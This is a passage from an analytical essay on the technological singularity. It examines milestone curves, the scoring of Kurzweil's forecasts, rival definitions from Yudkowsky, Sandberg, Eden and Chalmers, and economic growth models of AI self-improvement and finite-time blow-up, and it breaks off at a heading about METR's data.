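One version uses a list by the physicist Theodore Modis of 27 milestones, from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. Many entries combine several developments. One covers the structure of DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy, the Second World War, the Cold War and Sputnik. Splitting that entry into six would make acceleration in the twentieth century look much faster, while merging it with the internet would make it look slower. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber warned in 2007 that such lists may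 reflect memory more than history, since people remember recent events in finer detail.

Modis disagreed with Kurzweil's conclusion. In a 2002 paper he fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to the milestones and preferred the S-curve, which implied that the rate of change had already peaked and would decline.

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, found that Kurzweil had also misidentified his own curve. Exponential growth gives a straight line when only the vertical axis is logarithmic. A straight line on two logarithmic axes indicates a power law, and here the best fit was a hyperbola:

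rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t),

where t is the year and the rate is in milestones per year. In 1829, two hundred years before the singular date, this gives about one milestone per century. Two thousand years before that date, it gives about one per millennium. So Kurzweil's chart did contain a finite-time singularity after all, sixteen years earlier than the date he had announced.

Korotayev did the same with a list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, who had worked independently of Modis and from different sources. The two results were very close to each other and to von Foerster's population curve. The exponent in the table is the power to which the remaining time is raised, and an exponent of 1 means an exact hyperbola.

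| Data | Singular date | Exponent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Modis's milestones | 2029 | 1.003 |
| Panov's milestones | 2027 | 1.01 |
| World population, von Foerster | 2026.87 | 0.99 |

Korotayev had serious doubts about how both men had chosen and dated their milestones, but this agreement persuaded him that the pattern was real. Each fit to the milestones accounts for 99.9 percent of the variation. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the gaps in Modis's list run from 6 billion years down to 45 years. Over such a range, individual rates could typically be wrong by half and the curve would still account for about 99 percent of the variation.

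The agreement may also come from how people divide the past. Modis names about three milestones for each power of ten in years before the present, with roughly three between 10 billion and 1 billion years ago, three between 1 billion and 100 million, and so on. Anyone who spaces events like that will get a hyperbola that ends close to the date of writing, whatever the events are. Modis and Panov both wrote in the early 2000s, so if people naturally divide the past this way, two independent lists would agree even without a law of evolution behind them.

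Kelly had noticed a version of this in 2006, after the blogger Kevin Drum extended one of the charts to the present and the line ran straight to "now". Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid", and he was right that nobody can extend a line that way when the time axis is logarithmic. But for the same reason, the chart cannot support a date. Kelly's claim that a chart drawn in 1800 would have pointed to 1800 again depends on which events its author would have selected.

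Korotayev reached the opposite conclusion from Kurzweil about what happens near 2029. World population followed the same kind of curve, a hyperbola, but began to fall below it decades before the singular date. He therefore reads the date as a sign that acceleration is ending, and expects the pace of change to slow over the long term. The mathematics implies that the hyperbolic trend must end, because a hyperbola cannot continue through its singular date, but it doesn't show whether a slowdown or very fast finite growth comes next.

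Even before then, the formula implies nearly five new milestones between 2000 and 2026, and by 2026 another one every year and a half, each on a par with the Industrial Revolution. This prediction allows only a rough test, which the formula cannot fail because there is no agreed rule for what counts as a milestone. A supporter could count the smartphone, gene editing and large language models, while a sceptic could treat them all as parts of the information revolution that Panov dates to 1950.

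### Kurzweil's predictions, scored

Kurzweil's shorter-range predictions are easier to check. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* has chapters of predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In 2010 he graded his 147 predictions for 2009, judging 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. Counting the first two groups as successes, he claimed a success rate of 86 percent.

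Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, got a much lower figure in 2013. He divided the same chapter into 172 statements and had nine volunteers rate them. About 42 percent of their judgements were "true" or "weakly true", and slightly more were "false" or "weakly false". The volunteers could not decide on the rest.

Much of the gap probably comes from the difference between a technology existing and people using it. Kurzweil had predicted, for example, that people would commonly use telephones that translated speech. Such software was on sale in 2009, but few people used it, so the prediction passes only if the judge accepts that the product existed as enough. Kurzweil also gave himself credit for predictions that were only a year or two late, which is reasonable for a forecast about the next century but generous for one made ten years ahead. Because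 he was grading his own predictions, he had more at stake than the volunteers, though they were not specialists and often disagreed with each other.

Even 42 percent is hard to interpret. Kurzweil attached no probabilities to individual predictions, so they have no Brier score, and nobody made rival predictions in 1999 to serve as a baseline. Albright's judges had counted a similar share of the forecasts in *The Year 2000* as correct, although those forecasts extended three times as far ahead. For computers and communication, Kurzweil's main subject, the share was about 80 percent. But Kurzweil's statements were often more specific, which made them easier to get wrong.

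His predictions for 2019 did much worse. Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 34 volunteers and 105 statements, and more than half the judgements were plain "false". Only about a quarter were "true" or "weakly true". Kurzweil had expected that by then computers would be largely invisible, most images would be projected straight onto the retina, and life expectancy would be over one hundred. In the United States it was about 79. The price of computing had continued to fall roughly as he expected, but this didn't bring about the changes he predicted in displays and life expectancy.

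## From 2007: sorting the rival definitions

By 2005, "singularity" could mean either Vinge's event, after which nobody could predict what would follow, or the one Kurzweil had forecast for a particular date. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who belonged to neither camp, tried to separate the claims in a short essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He identified three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a much stronger one.

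| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely | Kurzweil, the futurist John Smart |
| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then be different in kind | Only a mind at least as intelligent could know what a superhuman one will do, so that future is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
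| Intelligence explosion | Improved minds can improve minds further, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement sets off more than one other of similar size, and superintelligence follows quickly | Good, Yudkowsky himself |

The schools' core claims support each other, but their strong claims conflict. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099. The event-horizon school says forecasting fails beyond that point. The forecast also contradicts a strong intelligence explosion, because progress should outpace the old curve once machines do the designing.

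He doesn't explain why an event horizon and an intelligence explosion conflict, but they do if both are strict. Expecting superhuman minds to keep improving themselves until they reach physical limits is a forecast of what such minds will do, and a strict event horizon rules out such forecasts. The two are compatible if the event horizon only prevents us from predicting the details.

The strong explosion claim is the only one of the six with a numerical threshold, like that of a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads to 0.9 more on average, a single improvement produces ten in total, counting itself, before the process dies out. If each leads to 1.1 more, the fiftieth round alone contains about 117 improvements. A small difference in this number can therefore decide whether the process dies out or keeps growing, but the essay gives no way to measure it, or to tell when two improvements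 are of similar size.

### Nine meanings

In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute collected a longer list of nine meanings from the literature. Here they are grouped by what is supposed to change.

| What changes | Meaning | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it |
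| Speed | Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology |
| Speed | Infinite progress | Progress in some field becomes infinitely fast at a finite date |
| Speed | Inflection point | Growth stops speeding up and begins to slow |
| Intelligence | Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop |
| Intelligence | Emergence of superintelligence | Smarter-than-human minds appear, by any route |
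| Foresight | Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to predict |
| Organisation | Phase transition | A new form of organisation takes over, such as humanity's successors |
| Organisation | Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings larger payoffs and more instability, until a crisis |

The list includes both infinite progress and an inflection point, which can't both be true of the same quantity at the same time. Sandberg thought that few people, if any, found infinite progress plausible. There is an argument for the inflection point, although Yudkowsky had dismissed it as a definition with none. Suppose that the universe contains a finite number of useful facts and that the remaining ones get harder to find. Knowledge then follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the brief passage from knowing very little to knowing nearly everything.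 D. J. LePoire fitted curves of this kind to the history of physics and put the midpoint at 1925, so by this definition physics had its singularity a century ago.

The two meanings that concern intelligence, an intelligence explosion and the emergence of superintelligence, are easy to confuse. An intelligence explosion requires machines (or enhanced people) to do the improving. If human engineers built a superintelligence that never designed anything, superintelligence would have emerged without an explosion.

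Different meanings also need different evidence. Sandberg thought historical growth data could be relevant to claims about speed but probably couldn't support or undermine claims about an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon. He found a "notable lack" of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur, and suggested that this might be the field's most important and hardest problem. None of the nine meanings is about change happening faster than people can adapt, though a complexity disaster comes close.

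### Two conditions, then three

Another way to sort the accounts is to look for what they have in common. For *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), the computer scientist Amnon Eden and his co-editors invited economists, scientists and philosophers to say exactly what the singularity hypothesis claims and whether anything could refute it. In the introduction, Eden, Moor and colleagues observed that accounts disagreed about causes, timescale and even whether machines or enhanced humans would be involved, but all shared two elements, acceleration and discontinuity. They treated the pair as necessary and sufficient for a manuscript to be about the singularity, a test that is much easier to apply to an essay than to real events.

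Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, added superintelligence as a third element and explained in a footnote that the earlier version had taken it to be implied. He now wrote that "all careful expositions" of a singularity by the middle of the century shared three features:

- Acceleration: some quantity, such as intelligence or computing power per dollar, grows at an increasing pace.
- Discontinuity: human history reaches a turning point, beyond which people can't understand or foresee events.
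- Superintelligence: minds appear that are so far beyond ours that IQ scores no longer mean anything for them.

The third condition excludes a lot, because the first two don't imply it. It excludes Ulam's sentence about his conversation with von Neumann, which Eden calls the canonical definition, because that sentence doesn't mention superhuman minds. It also excludes von Foerster's population curve and the work of Alvin Toffler, whom the 2012 introduction praised for observing both acceleration and discontinuity. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* describes a narrower usage, common in business, which refers to companies disrupted by exponentially improving technologies and so also fails the third condition.

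Eden also leaves out some people who expect superintelligence. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts both acceleration and superintelligence, but argues that on a cosmic scale the next step will matter no more than earlier ones. Eden therefore counts him as a critic, though he would be a believer if the singularity were defined simply as the arrival of superintelligence.

Because the formula describes only "careful" accounts, its defender can also dismiss any counterexample that lacks one of the three features as careless. And "discontinuity" covers both a break in events and a break in foresight, which don't have to occur together. The philosopher David Thorstad, who argues against the hypothesis, defines the break more specifically. In his version, the accelerating growth of some quantity leads to a point after which "our fate depends largely on how we interact with artificial agents". That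 is still vague, but historians could at least argue about whether it had happened.

### Chalmers's argument

The most exact version of the intelligence definition comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set aside a loose sense, in which ever-faster change has unpredictable consequences, and a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence become infinite. He kept Good's intelligence explosion as the core meaning and defined three levels of machine:

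- AI is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

(Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who heard Chalmers give the argument as a talk, complained in an article for IEET that he refused to define these terms. The published paper does define them.) The argument then has three premises and a conclusion. Each carries the proviso "absent defeaters", which sets certain obstacles aside:

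1. People will build AI within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.
4. So AI++ will arrive within centuries, or slightly later.

Chalmers offers two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate it. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. He admits that evolution may have needed enormous luck or a history too complex to repeat.

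The second premise depends on how people first build AI. Some methods of producing intelligence are hard to improve. Biological reproduction produces human-level minds, but getting better at reproducing doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar limit, since a more accurate copy of a brain is not a more intelligent one. People can probably improve a learning algorithm, however. This premise looks stronger now than in 2010 because developers of the leading AI systems use machine learning.

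The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which in turn depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine designs a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and superintelligence requires a hundredfold increase, the process takes 49 rounds. If the time per round, or generation time, is one year, superintelligence arrives within decades. If it is four years, the process takes almost two centuries, and the third premise is false as stated even though every machine is more intelligent than its designer. Chalmers avoids this problem by assuming that such machines will run on hardware much faster than the brain.

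His evidence for proportionality is thin. He points out that Alan Turing's advantage over an average person in design ability was fairly small, but that Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper objects that this evidence suggests only that the thesis holds at some points, whereas the argument needs it to keep holding as intelligence rises. Chalmers had partly anticipated this, noting that the thesis needs to hold only for one type of system and for a limited number of rounds. That makes the thesis easier to support, but a comparison of two people is still very weak evidence about what would happen in round 30.

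Chalmers deals better with the complaint that intelligence can't be measured on a single scale, which Riemer and Peter raised against Altman in 2026. His argument doesn't need to mention intelligence if some ability, such as programming, helps its owner build systems with more of the same ability. That ability would grow explosively, and so would any others that rise with it. This version supports a weaker conclusion, because abilities unconnected with programming might not improve at all. Chalmers thinks a connection is more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

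Chalmers defines a defeater as something that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. If the term covered anything that prevented superintelligence, the conclusion would be trivial. Defeaters include disinclination, active prevention, and disasters such as nuclear war. He considers motivation the most likely obstacle, since people might decide not to build AI+, or AI+ might decide not to build its successors.

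The defeaters make the argument more believable and harder to refute. If governments banned AI research for two hundred years and no superintelligence appeared, the argument would still stand. An energy shortage could count as a defeater or as a sign that the ability was never there, and Chalmers concedes that the distinction is blurry. Because the first time limit is "within centuries", nobody alive today is likely to see the prediction fail.

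More recent versions are easier to check. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* separates the feedback loops by what AI improves. A software explosion needs only better software, an AI-technology explosion also needs better chip designs, and a full-stack explosion needs AI to improve chip production as well. The delays differ greatly because training a new model is much faster than building a chip factory. *Rebooting the singularity*, which Tom Davidson of Forethought co-wrote, moves the starting point to when AI systems become able to contribute to AI research, and defines the hypothesis as a period of rapid technological progress after that. Observers can check whether AI is contributing long before any machine surpasses the best humans. But this definition covers only the speed of progress and no longer includes superintelligence.

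### A singularity within a lifetime

Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, defines the singularity as a period in which technology advances much faster than before, major breakthroughs come within extremely short times, and together they fundamentally change the human condition within a timeframe relevant to one person's lifespan. Erden adds that by the end of the process, many of humanity's material problems will have been solved within short periods, often understood as days or weeks.

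The definition doesn't require infinite growth, so objections to literal infinity don't affect it. It is also neutral on whether progress eventually levels off, because Erden is concerned only with how the process starts and its first stages. AI isn't part of the definition either. Erden argues separately that AI would be the main driver, and that the machine learning of early 2025 was not capable of this, so someone can reject that argument and keep the definition. Using a lifespan as the unit of time rules out the spread of farming, which transformed human life over thousands of years.

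The other terms have no measure. An American born in 1900 who lived to 80 saw the first aeroplanes, antibiotics, nuclear weapons and people on the Moon, while US life expectancy rose from about 47 to about 74. That seems a fundamental change in the human condition within one lifetime. If the twentieth century isn't meant to count, the phrase "extremely short" has to exclude it, but Erden doesn't say where between a week and a lifetime the limit lies. Erden also gives no rule for deciding which breakthroughs are major, so two people who agreed on every fact could still disagree about whether a singularity had occurred.

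### Three imagined histories

Superintelligence, acceleration and unpredictability may well arrive together. But if one of them occurs without another in even a single coherent possible history, the first does not logically require the second.

Superintelligence could arrive without acceleration. Sandberg calls this a linear takeover and bases it on a sketch by Yudkowsky. For example, nearly everyone might score between 100 and 110 on some scale of ability, while machines start at zero and gain one point a year. For a century the machines are worse than almost any human. Over the next ten years they overtake nearly everybody, and fifty years after that they score 160. People would probably experience those ten years as a sudden leap, because they notice differences near their own level most, even though the machines improved at a steady rate. For this to happen, something must keep such capable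 machines from speeding up their own development. Governments might bar them from research, for example, which in Chalmers's terms is a defeater.

Acceleration without superintelligence is easier to imagine. Suppose AI never gets beyond the level of 2010, but poor countries become rich and educate their children. The number of researchers doubles, their discoveries make education cheaper, and the number doubles again in less time. World economic growth rises from 3 percent a year to 6 and then 12, until everyone with the talent and desire to do research is doing it. No mind in this scenario is better than the best minds of today. World population growth sped up in a similar way until the 1960s.

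Unpredictability can arise without either of them. Sandberg describes a model by Kay Hamacher in which supply and demand set the price and quantity of a product in turn. The market settles down for some kinds of supply and demand, but for others it becomes chaotic, and small errors in forecasters' knowledge of the present grow exponentially.

Imagine a country whose technology never changes and whose farmers decide how much wheat to plant by looking at last year's harvest. A simple rule with the same kind of behaviour is

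next year's share = r × this year's share × (1 − this year's share),

where the share is the fraction of farmland planted with wheat and r measures how strongly farmers react. At first r is 2.8. The share settles at 64 percent from almost any starting point, and anyone can forecast it decades ahead. Then the farmers become more excitable, and r rises to 4. Two forecasters now disagree slightly about this year's share, one putting it at 30.0 percent and the other at 30.1. For the harvest eight years ahead, the first predicts 45 percent and the second 72. Measuring the fields ten times more accurately would add only three or four years to the useful range of a forecast, since errors double every year on average. The prediction horizon has shrunk from decades to a few years, and neither the growth of technology nor the ability of machines gave any warning of it.

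## From 1993: the singularity as a property of growth equations

The farmers' wheat became unpredictable without any growth. Economists' models of a singularity mostly deal with the opposite case, in which growth feeds on itself so strongly that an equation can reach infinity on a date anyone can calculate. The simplest such equation is

A′ = kA^r,

where A is the growing quantity, such as population or technology, A′ is the amount added per year, and k is a constant. The exponent r measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. If A doubles, the yearly addition becomes 2^r times as large.

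When r is 1, the solution is the ordinary exponential A = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting value and t is the number of years. When r is above 1, collecting the A terms on one side and integrating gives

A = [A₀^(1−r) − k(r − 1)t]^(−1/(r−1)).

The expression in square brackets shrinks by the same amount every year. A becomes infinite when it reaches zero, which happens at

t* = A₀^(1−r) / (k(r − 1)).

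t* is 1 divided by the product of (r − 1) and the starting growth rate. A quantity that starts out growing at 10 percent a year becomes infinite after 10 years if r is 2, after 20 years if r is 1.5, after 100 years if r is 1.1, and never if r is 1. Small differences in r are hard to see for a long time. Starting from 1, the quantity reaches 148 after 50 years if r is 1 and 169 if r is 1.01. Only the second case has a singularity, about 950 years later.

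### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster's population curve has an r of about 2, which he and his colleagues explained only by comparing humanity to a coalition playing against nature. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, derived the same exponent from economic assumptions:

1. Output per person is Ap^(α−1), where A is now the level of technology, p is population and α is a number below 1. Better technology raises output per person, and crowding more people onto the same land lowers it.
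2. Population grows when people have more than they need to survive and shrinks when they have less. Output per person therefore stays at that level, and every improvement in technology turns into extra people. In growth rates, p′/p = (A′/A) / (1 − α).
3. Everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. Technology therefore grows in proportion to the number of people: A′/A = gp, where g is research productivity per person.
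4. Together these give p′/p = gp / (1 − α), so p′ is proportional to p², and r is 2.

The model predicts that the growth rate of population rises in proportion to population. Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years. In the simplest regression, the growth rate in percent was 0.524 times the population in billions, and this rule accounted for 92 percent of the variation. The table compares the rule's predictions with actual growth in the years after each date. The last row uses recent United Nations figures.

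| Year | Population (billions) | Growth by the rule (% a year) | Actual growth (% a year) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 1500 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 1750 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 1900 | 1.63 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 1960 | 3.02 | 1.58 | 2.02 |
| 1980 | 4.45 | 2.33 | 1.81 |
| 2025 | 8.2 | 4.3 | under 1 |

The 92 percent figure depends heavily on the twentieth century, when growth rates were highest. When Kremer gave long periods more weight than short ones, the multiplier hardly changed, at 0.504, but the share of variation explained fell to 62 percent.

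Kremer also found a natural experiment. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from each other. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have developed better technology and denser populations. By about 1500, the Old World had 4.85 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026. Tasmania lacked even Australian technologies such as the boomerang, and the last people on Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. If size made no difference, the chance of all five regions ranking in order of size would be 1 in 120. This is suggestive, but it is a single ranking of five places that also differed in climate and in the plants and animals available for farming. When Kremer used the model to calculate densities, the result for the Americas was about a sixth of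 the actual figure.

The rule fails after about 1960, when growth stopped rising with population. Kremer's fuller model allows for this. In it, population takes time to respond to better technology, so incomes can rise slowly, and above a certain income people have fewer children. Kremer notes that without this change the simple model would produce an infinite population in finite time. With data ending in 1990, the statistical evidence for a break was still weak and appeared only when the regression treated long and short periods alike. By 2025 the rule predicted a growth rate more than four times the actual one.

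Only one half of the loop has clearly broken. More researchers may still produce more ideas, but better technology no longer produces more people.

### Growth modes, random shocks and Nordhaus's tests

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson, the economist who had argued with Vinge in 1998, fitted the same long history of world output with a series of exponentials instead of a hyperbola. Each grew far faster than the one before. The economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years in the industrial era. The growth rate jumped about 280-fold and then 60-fold. Another jump in that range would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

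Hanson thought a new growth mode might appear within a century. A world economy that doubled every month would count as a singularity for most people, though output would be finite at every date. A series of ever-faster exponentials is hard to distinguish from a hyperbola in rough historical data. But two jumps between modes are a very small sample, and the pattern alone doesn't show what would cause a third.

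In 2020, David Roodman of Open Philanthropy added randomness to the hyperbolic growth model. In his version, world output tends to grow faster as it gets larger, but random shocks raise or lower it, so there is a range of possible paths. When he fitted the model to output over the last twelve thousand years, the median path reached infinity in 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that growth is less stable than most economists assume, and did not expect output to become infinite.

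A commenter under *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of this research, objected that the model treats each period's shock as independent of the last. Historically, slow periods tend to follow slow periods. Given some forty years of relative stagnation, the commenter would therefore move Roodman's date at least 20 to 40 years later. The commenter also thought that population growth may have driven the earlier acceleration, in which case a model of total output alone extrapolates a process that has stopped.

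In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) modelled how steadily improving computers and software, which he called "information capital", would affect ordinary economic statistics. His model economy produces goods with labour and information capital, and the outcome depends on how easily this capital can replace labour. If replacement is difficult, scarce workers hold back growth. If it is easy enough, capital earns nearly all income, and growth then depends on an input that the economy can make more of. In one simulation, with information capital improving by 10 percent a year, growth rose beyond the range of his chart after about 70 years.

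Output in that model eventually follows a double exponential, as in Kurzweil's model, so it has no finite-time singularity. Nordhaus instead defined the singularity as economic growth of more than 20 percent a year.

He applied six tests to American data, of which two were positive, three negative and one ambiguous. If the two positive trends continued, they would still take about a century or more to reach the threshold. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, led by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, now updates some of these tests every month. Its *Tracking the economic singularity* rates 12 indicators by how far each has moved from its behaviour before 2020.

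| Test | Nordhaus | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous | Not tracked |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing faster than output | Negative | Not tracked |
| Information capital's share of all capital is rising | Positive | Strong on one measure, mild on two |
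| Official figures are missing a productivity boom | Negative | Not yet tracked |

Across the 12 indicators, the July update found strong evidence in two, mild evidence in four and none either way in six. Output growth was around its historical average. The two strong ratings are less dramatic than they sound because both series were already rising before 2020, and the lab's method counts the continuation of an old upward trend as evidence. The two indicators are also versions of the two tests that Nordhaus had marked as positive, so the overall results have changed little.

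Other figures for growth in productivity (output per hour worked) are more favourable but vary. Fortune (2026) reports Brynjolfsson's own estimate that American productivity grew by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article reprinted in The Nightly, puts the growth at about 1.9 percent, just below the long-run average. *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (2026), from the investment firm GSFM, gives 2.9 percent for the year to the first quarter of 2026. GSFM attributes much of this to spending on AI equipment, which adds to output but requires few workers.

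Brynjolfsson thinks the country is starting to benefit from its earlier investment in AI, but says several more periods of growth are needed to confirm it. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* warns that the government's budget forecasters are already counting on the gains. None of these figures is near 20 percent. The tests might also give little warning, because they measure the whole economy, and AI could speed up its own development well before overall economic growth changes.

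### When software does the research

With AI, better technology could once again produce more researchers, which would restore the broken half of Kremer's loop. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) gives a simple version. While humans do the engineering, AI's intelligence grows exponentially, doubling every 18 months. Once AI is as intelligent as its engineers, it takes over the engineering, and r changes from 1 to 2. If humans start 100 times more intelligent than AI, AI catches up after ten years, and its intelligence becomes infinite about two years later.

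The date depends little on the size of the initial gap. A gap 100,000 times larger would delay the singularity by less than 25 years. The date depends far more on the assumed change in r, for which there is no evidence. If r rose only to 1.1, the final stage would take about 22 years instead of two. Kendiukhov calls a machine more intelligent than people a "weak" singularity and infinite growth a "strong" one, and reasons that the strong one would include every other kind.

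More recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for research in general:

A′ = δL^λ A^(1−β).

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. In the AI version, A is the efficiency of AI software, or how much it can do with a given amount of computing power. The two exponents have plain meanings:

- λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many make twice as much progress. If it is 0.5, they make only 41 percent more, because people duplicate work and get in each other's way.
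- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, every doubling of efficiency halves the percentage improvement that the same team can make in a year.

Now suppose that AI systems do the research as well as people can. Twice the computing power runs twice as many of them, and so does twice the efficiency. Research labour is then computing power C times efficiency, L = CA, and substituting this into Jones's equation gives

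A′ = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

If the stock of chips is fixed, this becomes the equation at the start of the section, with r = 1 + λ − β. It has a singularity if λ is greater than β. In that case, each doubling of efficiency adds more to research, through the extra AI researchers, than it takes away by making ideas harder to find.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate the ratio λ/β, which they call the return to research. If progress has been steady, the ratio equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume both have been tripling every year, which gives a ratio of 1, exactly on the borderline.

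That estimate is very rough. They cite other figures for the growth of efficiency, from 2.5-fold a year for the initial training of the largest models to tenfold for AI development as a whole. If research effort still triples, these give ratios of 0.8 and 2.1, on opposite sides of the borderline. The ratio also doesn't determine when the singularity would arrive. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.1. If they are 0.12 and 0.10, the ratio is the same but r is only 1.02, and at the same starting growth rate the singularity takes five times as long.

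Today's AI systems can't do all of the research, so Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how much each improvement in AI helps. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' results on many tests. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself, without more staff or chips, if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate the current figure at about 9 percent, based on engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work.

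Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the number that Yudkowsky left undefined in his chain-reaction threshold. On their figures, the feedback is about 0.6 of the strength needed for self-sustaining acceleration. But the 15 percent threshold assumes a return to research of 1. With a return of 2.1, the threshold would be about 7 percent, and the same 9 percent would exceed it. Engineers may also misjudge how much AI helps them. Cunningham and colleagues say that the feedback has been getting stronger, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

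Such an acceleration could also be brief. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power at all, training would only become twice as efficient. Progress might speed up for a while and then stall until someone improved the other process. AI might also get much better at improving algorithms but only slowly better at most other work, in which case growth in the wider economy need not accelerate.

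### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

When r is 1 or more, an equation with a power of A allows only exponential growth or growth that goes to infinity at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which Forethought published in August, shows that this restriction comes from the choice of equation.

Suppose that A′ can be any positive function f(A). The time needed to climb a small step dA is dA/f(A), so the time needed to reach infinity is the sum of all these steps:

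t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity.

If this total is finite, there is a singularity, which the paper calls the blow-up condition. The condition holds for f(A) = A², but not for f(A) = A log A, even though growth is then faster than any exponential. Starting from 2.7, a quantity that follows A′ = A log A reaches 15 after one unit of time, 1,618 after two, over 500 million after three and about 5 × 10²³ after four. Anyone living through this would call it an explosion, but the quantity never reaches infinity. Kendiukhov noted the same exception in 2020. An AI system's ability would also stay finite if it grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next, 30 percent the month after, and so on.

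Such exceptions are rare with smooth equations, but the paper argues that they become normal once a model includes the time each round of improvement takes. An AI system has to design its successor, which then needs training and testing before it can contribute. If each round takes a fixed time, no rule for improvement can produce a singularity, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any date and each adds a finite amount.

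A singularity requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the generation times must shrink towards zero quickly enough to have a finite sum. The size of each improvement hardly matters, as long as the improvements add up to infinity. Even adding 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on would be enough.

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff gave the classic example in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and AI systems take over the work of making computers faster. After the first doubling they work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total is 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years, after which speed is infinite.

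Now suppose that no round can take less than three months, perhaps because factories need that long to make a new chip. The table shows when each doubling finishes, in years from the start.

| Doublings completed | Speed | No floor | Three-month floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.875 | 4 |
| 6 | 64 | 3.94 | 4.25 |
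| 10 | 1,024 | 3.996 | 5.25 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 3.999996 | 7.75 |

With the floor, there is no singularity. After the fourth doubling, growth is exponential, at four doublings a year. The two histories are identical for the first three and three-quarter years, so measuring speed during that time could not show people which one they were living in. They would have to learn about the floor some other way, such as from the time it takes to build and equip a factory.

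The paper argues that a floor on generation times is very likely, because developing the next generation of chip-making machines takes decades and improving a model's initial training takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but this accounts for only a small part of its improvement at research. The paper therefore predicts that growth will move from a slow exponential to a much faster one and then level off. This is an engineering judgement that isn't based on measured generation times. The paper suggests that governments could require the leading AI companies to report these times.

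Ruling out infinity is also only partly reassuring, because finite growth can still be very fast. In the table, speed still grows 16-fold every year once the floor takes effect. If the floor were one day instead of three months, speed would have risen a thousandfold by just before the four-year mark and would then double every day. The paper points out that a steady tenfold speed-up of AI research would pack a decade of progress into each year without changing the shape of the curve.

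### Fitting a singularity to METR's data

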